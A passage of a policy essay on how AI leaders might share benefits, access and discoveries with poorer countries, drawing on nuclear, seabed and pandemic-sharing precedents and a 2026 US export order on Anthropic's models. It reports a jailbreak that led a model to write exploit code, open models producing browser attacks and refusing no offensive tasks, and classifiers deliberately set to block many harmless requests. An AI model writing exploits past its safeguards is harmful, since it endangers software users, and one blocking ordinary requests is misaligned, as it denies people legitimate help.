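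No influenza pandemic has yet tested the contracts. In an emergency, a government could still stop a factory in its country from exporting doses the manufacturer had promised. The framework also covers physical samples more clearly than genetic sequences, so a company that can make a vaccine from a downloaded sequence may be able to avoid the contract.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend this bargain to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which is meant to contain the details. They missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex.

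Negotiators disagree mostly about control of the data. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, and that users are not required to sign enforceable contracts. WHO would then not know whom to ask for vaccines. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that the September talks were friendly but slow. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. The United States left WHO in January 2026.

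### What made sharing hold

| Subject | What other countries could withhold | What they were to get | What has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Their promise not to build weapons | Peaceful technology, in no stated amount | About €111 million a year in aid, besides commercial sales |
| Seabed minerals | Their consent to the rules | Reserved areas, a share of proceeds and, until 1994, technology | Exploration contracts but no mining revenue |
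| Physical genetic samples | The samples | Whatever each contract provides | No reliable total |
| Genetic sequences | Almost nothing, once online | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | $10,588 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Almost nothing | Two billion doses by the end of 2021 | Less than half on time, nearly all by the end of 2023 |
| Influenza vaccines | Virus samples | Around a tenth of pandemic production, and $28 million a year | The annual payments; no pandemic has tested the rest |

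Benefit-sharing was generally more reliable where poorer countries controlled something the leaders needed. The influenza framework and the Cali Fund are the best comparison, because both ask drug companies to pay for biological material from other countries. A company has to sign a contract to get a flu virus from WHO's laboratories, but can download a gene sequence without paying. The Cali Fund received $10,588 over 21 months, while flu manufacturers owed about $49 million over the same period.

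Voluntary sharing has sometimes worked. States' contributions to the IAEA's aid fund are voluntary, like those of companies to the Cali Fund, yet states paid at least 92% of the target in every year from 2015 to 2024. Countries that want to preserve the NPT have a reason to pay, but the fund's design probably helps too. Each state's share is published, as is a list of who paid, and the amounts are small. The United States' share of the 2024 target was €24 million. Even so, 50 of the 177 members, including Spain and Chile, paid nothing that year. COVAX also delivered many vaccine doses through goodwill, although a delay of a year or two in a pandemic leads to more deaths.

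Bargaining power can also run out. The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. Countries without nuclear weapons could therefore have demanded more disarmament and more technology in return for renewal, and again at each later renewal. In 1995 the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. A state can still withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but withdrawal is too drastic to be a good threat in a dispute over something like access to radiotherapy machines.

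The seabed negotiations suggest that agreeing early on how to share benefits is not enough. Governments wrote rules before any mining began, as advocates of sharing AI's gains want them to do for AI. The countries with the technology got these rules weakened within twelve years, and the one that never joined the treaty is now considering applications to mine under its own law.

### What AI leaders need from others

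Poorer countries have data that AI developers want, but developers have already copied most of what is public. Countries can no longer withhold that data, just as they can't withhold genetic sequences that are already in open databases. Hospital records, farm surveys and recordings of languages with little digital text are still worth bargaining over. A health ministry could give a developer access to X-ray images in exchange for free use of the resulting system in its clinics. Because data is hard to remove from a trained model, the contract would have to cover copies and later models from the start.

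**Minerals** give some countries bargaining power. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which chipmaking and many other industries need. Within weeks the United States agreed to suspend a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. But China is already an AI leader, and its power comes from dominating refining as well as mining. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but foreign companies own much of the industry and refine the metal elsewhere. Chipmakers also need only small quantities of minerals and can often pay more or find another source, so a single mining country would struggle to win large concessions from them.

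Countries with cheap energy have done better. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia offered AI companies power, land and large investments, and in 2025 the United States approved sales of advanced chips to both. But both countries are rich, and a poor one that offers only electricity competes with every other place that has some to spare. Its position improves once a company has built a data centre there, because the company cannot move the building. A government could ask for a share of the computing capacity as a condition of the permit, but it would have to put this in the contract before construction, while the company can still go elsewhere.

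Poorer countries have most of the world's AI users but bring AI companies little revenue. Their main advantage is that American and Chinese companies both want their markets. A government can ask each for better terms, as many did with American and Soviet reactor suppliers during the Cold War. This works only while there are rivals, so a country that relies on it should want contracts that last after the competition ends.

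In AI, the nearest equivalent to the NPT bargain would be sharing benefits in return for cooperation on safety. Adan and colleagues propose something similar in their framework, which combines redistribution and technology transfer with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Some proposals for an AI treaty would go further and offer advanced chips in return for accepting inspection.

Few countries could train a frontier model, however, so most countries' promises not to train one are worth very little. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He counts this as an advantage because it makes the technology easier to control, but it also lets the leading countries restrict chips without asking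 the countries that need them.

Help against misuse is worth more. Criminals in any country can download an open-weight model that is a few months behind the frontier, so leaders need other governments to guard chips against smuggling, arrest hackers and report attacks. Evidence of an attack may be the closest thing in AI to a virus sample. If a hospital in Jakarta is among the first victims of a new technique, every other hospital and the developers need its records.

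### Where the comparisons fail

Vaccine sharing is a misleading guide to sharing the use of AI. A dose sent to Ghana can't be used in Germany, but a model can serve a clinic in Ghana without any German losing access, as long as there are enough chips. Chips, like doses, can run short, and in a crisis governments would probably serve their own countries first, as they did with vaccines in 2021. A poor country that depends on computing capacity abroad therefore has reason to worry.

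The nuclear comparison is weakest on inspection and on separating peaceful from dangerous uses. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far a plant has enriched it, and a power reactor can run on uranium much less enriched than a bomb requires. But the same AI model can help a biologist design a vaccine or a pathogen, and its parameters fit on a few hard drives. An agreement to share a model in return for peaceful use would have to rely much more on monitoring how people used it.

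Negotiations are also slow compared with AI development. Governments began discussing payment for genetic sequences in 2016, when the best-known AI system was a program that played Go, and their next decisions on the Cali Fund are due in 2028. An AI treaty that took as long could end up like article V of the NPT, which sets exact terms for sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, a technology nobody wants any more. Setting shares as a percentage of capacity or revenue, as the influenza contracts do with vaccine production, would help because a percentage still applies when the product changes.

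Withholding something valuable can also hurt the country that does it. Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples could have delayed a vaccine for everyone, including Indonesians. A government that withheld evidence of an AI-assisted attack until it received chips would take a similar risk. The influenza framework reduced this risk by settling, before the next pandemic, what each side would get.

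## Can a leader share the technology itself without losing security or its lead?

An AI company that lets a hospital abroad use its best model can end the service at any time, whereas a vaccine maker can't take back doses it has delivered. Publishing the model's weights (its trained parameters) is also irreversible. Being able to withdraw access makes sharing safer for the leader, but it leaves a country that has built its clinics or tax offices around the model less secure.

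### Ways of sharing a model

The table lists ways of sharing the technology by how much they usually reduce the leader's advantage, from least to most. The order is rough, since a very large gift of chips could reduce it more than publishing a modest model.

| Way of sharing | What the recipient gains | What the leader loses | Can the leader withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised or regionally priced use | A finished system it can afford | Some revenue | Yes, by raising the price |
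| Structured access | The strongest models, within limits | The cost of checking users, and some know-how if they train on the outputs | Yes, within hours |
| Donated compute | Capacity to run and adapt models of its choice | Chips it could have used itself | Rented capacity yes, delivered chips no |
| Hosting in the recipient's country | Data that stays under local law | Sole physical control of the weights | Only if it keeps the keys |
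| Open weights | A model to keep, alter and run in private | Its head start with that model | No |
| Training methods | The ability to build models | Its head start with later models too | No |

Price cuts are the easiest to offer, and they are needed more than before because the best model has not become cheaper, though older capabilities have. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's strongest public model. The moderate month of use that Dennis and colleagues priced at $18 in January 2025 would now cost $48, or about 45% of monthly GDP per head in Ethiopia on the same income figures. The same use of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max would cost $8 at the overseas prices in Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026). Anthropic could match that price in Ethiopia and give up little revenue, because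 hardly anyone there pays the full price now, but it might lose money on each request.

Structured access lets a company offer one model on different terms to different people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. The public got Fable, in which classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each request) block anything that looks like help with a cyberattack. A few approved organisations got Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to defend their own software. The drawbacks for Fable's users are that Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and that it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A foreign health ministry might hesitate to leave its requests with an American company for a month.

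**Donated compute** need not create a rival, because a leader could give a partner enough to run one of the best open models but far too little to train its own. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, needs from eight to 64 or more of the newest AI chips, depending on the set-up, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by the estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, 64 chips would need about ten years to do as many.

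Hosting a model in a partner's country raises the risk that an employee steals the weights or that the host government seizes the machines. The company can encrypt the weights and keep the keys, but then it can also switch the system off, which is what the partner wanted to prevent. Governments may also restrict hosting. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China's draft rules would treat running a covered model abroad as exporting it, although a Chinese company that owned the foreign machines could get an automatic licence.

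Sharing methods for training frontier models is one of the riskier ways for a leader to share AI technology, because one method can produce more than one model. It also does little for poor countries, since only someone with a great many chips can use these methods. Methods for adapting an existing model to a new language or a particular clinic need far less computing, and a leader can teach them while giving up almost none of its lead.

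### Attack, defence and a head start

A request to find a flaw in a hospital's software may look the same whether it comes from the hospital or a criminal, and this is also true of many requests in biology.

Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before users receive the update, so anyone can study a fix and work out what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did this for six releases of the browser. For about $1,000 each, it produced working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. Skilled attackers could already do this, but the low price gives many more people a reason to try.

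When a company runs the model itself, it can refuse such requests and ban people who persist. It can do neither once the weights are public, because users can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Some open models have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers have used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

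There is still a good case for sharing with countries that lack the technology, because criminals will eventually get a comparable open model and the countries they attack need time to prepare. Britain's AI Security Institute tested recent open models and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

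Suppose attackers get a comparable model six months after the closed model is built. A country with access to the closed model from the start has six months to find and repair flaws in its power grid and hospitals, while one that gets access after five months has only one month. A country that never gets access starts on the same day as the attackers. Security is therefore a reason to give defenders in many countries early, supervised access, rather than publishing the strongest models at once or keeping them at home. Every additional user adds some risk of a leak, which is a reason to choose partners carefully but hardly a reason to choose only Americans.

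Early access to a model helps defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can often fix a flaw and release the repair within days, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to reach everyone. Early access would shorten that work but leave most of the delay. A leader therefore has a stronger case for withholding help with dangerous pathogens, even from its allies.

### The limited release of Mythos

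In spring 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive work, through a programme named Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company thought the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and admitted only a handful of organisations. At first all of them were American. Kerry (2026), a former acting US commerce secretary, reports in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that foreign diplomats complained to him about this.

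Anthropic later admitted international partners. By June, the European Commission had also recently gained access to the company's latest models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. European governments therefore began their defensive work weeks after their American counterparts, and then lost access to the model.

### The June 2026 export order

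On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order under which companies would voluntarily let the government test their strongest models before release. The order ruled out compulsory licences. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its approved partners. Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable and approved its launch, according to unnamed sources cited by The Irish Times.

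Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Friday 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with US officials.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon, and the company had 90 minutes to comply. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, according to Axios' *Scoop*. It covered everyone outside the United States and every foreign national inside it, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off all of them, including Americans. *Anthropic cuts top-tier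 AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) notes that earlier US controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware.

An official told Axios that the administration had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. He wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which he thought might take a few weeks. This is a real reason for a short delay, but American agencies would prepare while foreign ones waited.

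Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had revealed only minor flaws. It later reported that every model it tried, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order denied Britain and Canada a capability that anyone could have got by downloading a Chinese company's model.

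The order also left out OpenAI's models, although they had shown comparable abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over military uses of its technology. The administration said the order and the court case were unrelated, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked them, which made it harder for foreign governments to see the order as purely a security measure.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. European politicians had worried for some time that Washington could switch off their technology, and according to CEPA, an American research institute, even the most pro-technology voices in the European Parliament described the ban as a wake-up call. Kerry compares the damage to the Snowden affair of 2013, when President Obama reassured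 Americans that a surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos to its other partners, including those abroad. Meanwhile, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

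Anthropic also promised the US government early access to its strongest models, staff to work alongside official testers and a significant amount of compute. No foreign government got a comparable promise. At a G7 summit in France, Lutnick had suggested privileged access for "trusted partners", but CEPA warns that Washington could add or remove partners whenever it liked. This is why Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the dangers of benefit sharing. Washington asked its allies for nothing in return in June, but they now know how quickly it can cut them off.

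The nineteen-day cut-off did limited harm because Fable had been available for only three days. The same order would do far more damage to a hospital system that had relied on the model for two years. A leader could reduce that danger without giving up its technology, by promising several months' notice before a cut-off or by restricting only new models and letting existing users keep the ones they have. The promise would need an exception for emergencies, and it would be useful only if emergencies were narrowly defined.

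### What allies did about dependence

Governments were already trying to depend less on American AI. Early in June, before the order, the European Union had launched a "tech sovereignty" plan to build more data centres and chip factories. Kerry counts 46 countries with public money in about 135 national AI projects. The order increased support for these projects but not their supply of chips. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Axios that no other country is close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make Washington hesitate.

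Leicht thinks Chinese open models will be an attractive back-up for some uses. Some countries were already building on Chinese models before the order. Rakuten AI 3.0, which received government money and was Japan's largest model when it launched in March, is built on DeepSeek's V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Nobody can switch these models off, but their owners depend on China for the next version unless another company publishes something as good.

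### How far open weights trail

Since 2024, prominent open-weight models have been two to six months behind the closed frontier on the day of release. Raschka puts the lag at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, with no steady trend. The gap grows between releases because closed models keep improving. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Epoch AI estimated a longer lag for hacking ability, at six to seven months in October, compared with four months for general ability in May.

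Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher on Raschka's index than Fable 5 did, so the general ability that Washington's June order withheld from foreigners was free to download less than five months later. In December, Amazon, whose researchers had reported the jailbreak, released an open American model about as capable as Fable 5. The index does not measure hacking ability, which open models will probably take longer to match.

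Once an open rival has matched a closed model, publishing the closed one probably gives competitors little they don't already have. A company could therefore promise to release each model's weights a year after launch, except for any model still ahead of open ones in hacking or biology. Rivals could learn something from a released model's design, and the company would lose whatever it still earned from selling the model, but both drawbacks should shrink with time.

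However, few recipients could run the best open models themselves. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single AI chip. On the index Mozilla used in September, the best open model that fitted on one server scored about 10 points below the best overall, and the best that fitted on one chip scored about 23 points below. Most people who use a large open model therefore rent it from a company with enough chips, though they can at least change supplier, which Fable's customers could not do.

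### Why Chinese companies give their models away

Releasing their models openly has brought Chinese companies a very large number of users. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026) reports, using Hugging Face figures, that Qwen models had more than three billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. The number of people using them is much smaller, because one developer's system may download the same model many times.

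According to ChinaTalk, companies behind the frontier published their weights, giving up revenue to win trust, users and a brand. Publishing weights also let Chinese models spread abroad without an export licence while the United States restricted Chinese firms. Not everyone is convinced there is a single motive. In Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, the Meta researcher Ravid Shwartz Ziv wrote, "With the Chinese labs, we honestly don't know why".

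Chinese companies may have given up little revenue by releasing their weights. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. But closed providers took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. A company that is a few months behind can't charge much for its model, so it may as well give the weights away to become widely known. If this is the main motive, Chinese companies will share less as they catch up.

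Some Chinese AI firms are already limiting what they share. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, which had promised in August to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, released its next flagship without weights in November. Tencent and Moonshot still publish their weights, but they first reduced their newest models' ability to attack computer systems. This makes harm less likely while keeping the weights public, although a safety researcher they quote says that no method removes the risk completely.

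China's government is also becoming more cautious. In July, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, and in the same speech for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two. In October, two ministries proposed that companies should need a licence to export the core technology of a model that meets any of these conditions:

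- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations, which no released Chinese model had reached by 20 October;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, as four Chinese models had;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on one of several public measures, such as performance or volume of use.

The ranking condition would restrict a Chinese model as soon as it became a leading one. The draft may prove mild, because it exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures for open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear whether publishing weights would count as an export. But companies have had to register such exports since 16 October, and a developer might keep a model closed to avoid the uncertainty. Countries that chose Chinese open models to escape American controls could then be subject to Chinese controls.

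### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of building their models on American ones: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have collected billions of tokens from models such as Claude and GPT through intermediaries that hide where requests come from. They call this the core of the companies' strategy, though they accept that distillation itself is a legitimate technique.

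Bénin Web TV's *IA : Washington accuse six groupes chinois de « distillation » industrielle* (2026) reports that no court has ruled on the accusation and that China rejected similar ones in July. Other analysts doubt that distillation is central. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks that Moonshot clearly distilled Claude but that this is far from the whole explanation of Kimi K3, which is a much larger model than its open predecessors. The agencies' weaker claim, that distillation makes catching up faster and cheaper, is easier to believe. At Fable 5.2's current price, ten billion output tokens would cost $400,000, a trivial sum for any company that trains frontier models.

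Distillation is also hard to stop. In February, Anthropic accused three of the companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a keen ordinary user could reach in a few months. A company that cannot identify distillers by their number of requests may look at location, payment details or shared accounts instead, which would make access harder for honest customers in countries where people often share accounts or connect through intermediaries. If the company charged less in poor countries, resellers could buy accounts there for distillers elsewhere. A company that wants to offer regional prices probably has to sell through universities, ministries or telephone companies that know their users.

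If Chinese open models do depend heavily on distillation, American companies have been paying for part of the free technology that other countries use. Stopping distillation completely would protect the American lead but also slow the supply of free models. The leader could make up for this by publishing its own older models on terms it chooses.

### Why an open licence is not enough

Some governments and UN bodies hope to treat AI models as digital public goods, meaning open software, data or content that anyone may use and that serves development. The UN-backed Digital Public Goods Alliance judges candidates on nine criteria, including an open licence, respect for privacy and avoiding harm. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a 2026 assessment that the Asian Development Bank commissioned from the United Nations University, examines why hardly any AI system has qualified. The university's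 rector writes that the Alliance has formally recognised none, though the main text mentions a very small number of tentative approvals.

A licence may cover a model's weights and leave much else closed. Nobody can tell from the weights alone what the model was trained on, or whether its developers had the right to use that material. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none came with the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. The assessment therefore treats openness as a matter of degree and recommends a common scale for describing which parts of a system are open.

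A clinic can't use even a fully open system without computing capacity, staff who understand the model, and data in its patients' language. In the assessment's survey, experts from countries less prepared for AI gave more weight than others to free access, local adaptation and training. According to the assessment, openness without these can reproduce dependence. The survey had only 37 respondents, so the regional differences are suggestive at best, but the difficulty of running Kimi K3 supports the same conclusion.

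A licence also cannot prevent harm that arises later. A model that a developer tested in English may give dangerous advice after someone adapts it for use in Hausa, and the licence does not specify who must notice this or who should compensate a harmed patient. The assessment recommends continued testing, a record of who is responsible at each stage, and a way for people to complain. It also recommends that donors renew funding according to results, so that a project cannot keep its funding for years just because it was open at the start.

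Officials at the Asian Development Bank warn that demanding complete openness could make misuse easier, which would violate the requirement to avoid harm. The assessment accepts that some parts of a system may need managed access. For a model with dangerous abilities, the public good might then be a low-cost service that a public body runs for approved users.

An AI leader could follow most of the assessment's ten recommendations and lose little of its advantage. They include computing capacity for public-interest projects, data in neglected languages, and people in each country who can test a system before a ministry adopts it. If Anthropic or Alibaba paid for medical recordings in Hausa and trained Nigerian testers, a rival would learn nothing about how to build the next frontier model.

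## Who gets the scientific discoveries that AI makes?

A company can share what its AI system discovers without sharing the system. Sharing discoveries is the most literal form of the duty to share, because the Universal Declaration refers to sharing in scientific advancement, and AI now makes some of those advances. The companies that own the strongest systems choose which problems to work on, see the results first and decide what to publish.

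Discoveries should be easy for a leader in AI to share, since a rival who reads a new proof learns little about how to build the model that produced it. Companies have shared them freely when they had nothing to sell, but less so when a product or their reputation was at stake.

### What AlphaFold gave away

Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. It learned this from structures that scientists had deposited in a public archive since 1971, so it is one of the AI systems that best fit the "tree of knowledge" argument for sharing.

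In 2021 DeepMind opened a free database of predicted protein structures with EMBL-EBI, a European public research institute. A year later the database held more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every protein then known. Google DeepMind (2025) counts over 3 million users in more than 190 countries. TechBriefly's *AlphaFold database now covers 240 million protein structural predictions* (2026) reports that more than a third of them work in low- and middle-income countries. Most of the world's people live in those countries, so use is still unequal, but researchers there didn't need their own compute to get the predictions, because DeepMind had already run them. The number of users doesn't show how many of them discovered anything with the database, and a predicted structure is only an early step towards a drug.

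The terms changed with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs.

| Release | What outsiders could get | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, July 2021 | Code and trained parameters | Code from the start, parameters from January 2022 |
| AlphaFold database, from July 2021 | Predicted structures | Yes, with credit |
| AlphaFold 3 server, May 2024 | A limited number of predictions a day | No |
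| AlphaFold 3 code, November 2024 | Code, and parameters for academics who applied | No |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, also owns Isomorphic Labs, which uses AlphaFold to design drugs, some of them for Eli Lilly and Novartis. Alphabet therefore had a business to protect in 2024 that had hardly existed in 2021. The journal *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code, and more than a thousand scientists signed a letter objecting that nobody could properly check the results. DeepMind released the code six months later. In the same month, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that companies could use for free, so the advantage Alphabet gained by withholding AlphaFold 3 from other drug companies lasted only about half a year.

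Alphabet gave up little revenue by publishing AlphaFold 2 and its predictions, because it did not sell protein structures. Two DeepMind scientists also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. AlphaFold is therefore a good precedent for sharing discoveries that are useful to everyone and hard to sell, but we can't infer much from it about what a company will do with a promising drug.

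### Proofs from models that nobody else can use

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model much stronger than any the company sold found the proof in 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the computing cost at $6–10 million.

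OpenAI published the proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. But James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it was very hard to extract any human understanding from the 166 pages. Mathematicians mostly want a proof for the ideas in it, whereas a biologist can use a predicted protein structure without knowing how AlphaFold produced it.

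Maynard was one of 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, who signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems and could speed up real understanding. But they object that famous problems were useful because solving one used to require new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified, taught and passed on. A company that uses the problems as a benchmark takes only the answer. They also say that companies rush to announce results without properly citing the people whose work they used, and that students lose out when AI solves the kind of problems that supervisors often set to develop their skills.

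In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a Google DeepMind researcher writing for himself, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, and on some proofs too long for any one person to absorb. In his view, machine proofs would add to the same stock of tools. In the other response, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan complains that universities have rewarded people for output for decades and can hardly blame machines for producing it efficiently. Both have a point, but neither addresses who has to make the machine proofs intelligible. A company that publishes an unreadable proof gets the publicity, while mathematicians on university salaries do that work.

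The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) proposed a remedy for this. OpenAI had approached some of its nine members about an advisory board, and they set up an independent, unpaid group instead. After more than 600 replies from mathematicians, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked AI companies to:

- rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper and search the literature for earlier ideas to cite;
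- deposit it in a repository that no AI company controls;
- name the model, and publish the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the cost;
- say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve;
- pay for the work of understanding the results, through existing non-profit bodies that choose what to fund.

The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. OpenAI declined, saying it needed such tests to develop better tools for science, but it followed some of the group's other advice when it released 722 papers in October. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the papers fell into 372 groups of results, that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, and that it summarized the model's reasoning for ten results. If each group settled about one problem, the model failed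 on roughly nine in ten. Knowing that rate helps people judge the technology.

OpenAI handled its next big result more secretively. In late October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, is mathematically well defined. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company at first showed the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) says the committee accepted the proof in November. But the committee's members wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit. OpenAI had some reason to check the proof before publishing it, because a Cambridge team had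 found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof did not match the written one. But publishing the draft with a warning would have let more people check it.

### Working alongside a company's own model

OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That is a substantial gift, but the company keeps a stronger model for itself, and researchers who use the free models may end up competing with it.

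Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem for about a year, using several companies' AI, including OpenAI's. OpenAI started its own attempt after hearing a rumour of their progress. It finished within a week, and the two men then quickly released what they had. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about their approach than it admits. He also says the company offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for its rival. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority.

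OpenAI denies seeing the pair's work before they published it. At first it said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It later said more firmly that Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize*. That denial does not cover the project's earlier months. The two proofs differ considerably, which favours OpenAI's account. Quanta Magazine reports that both drew heavily on a strategy Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had published, so the two teams could have arrived at similar ideas honestly.

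In the blog post *A Modest Proposal*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2026) proposes that anyone who uses AI agents to get a result should publish how they did it, as experimental scientists do. He argues that this would help others use the methods and settle some disputes over priority. One commenter objects that a computer-checked proof is already easier to verify than most mathematics. But checking a proof doesn't reveal whose ideas went into it.

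### The enzyme dispute

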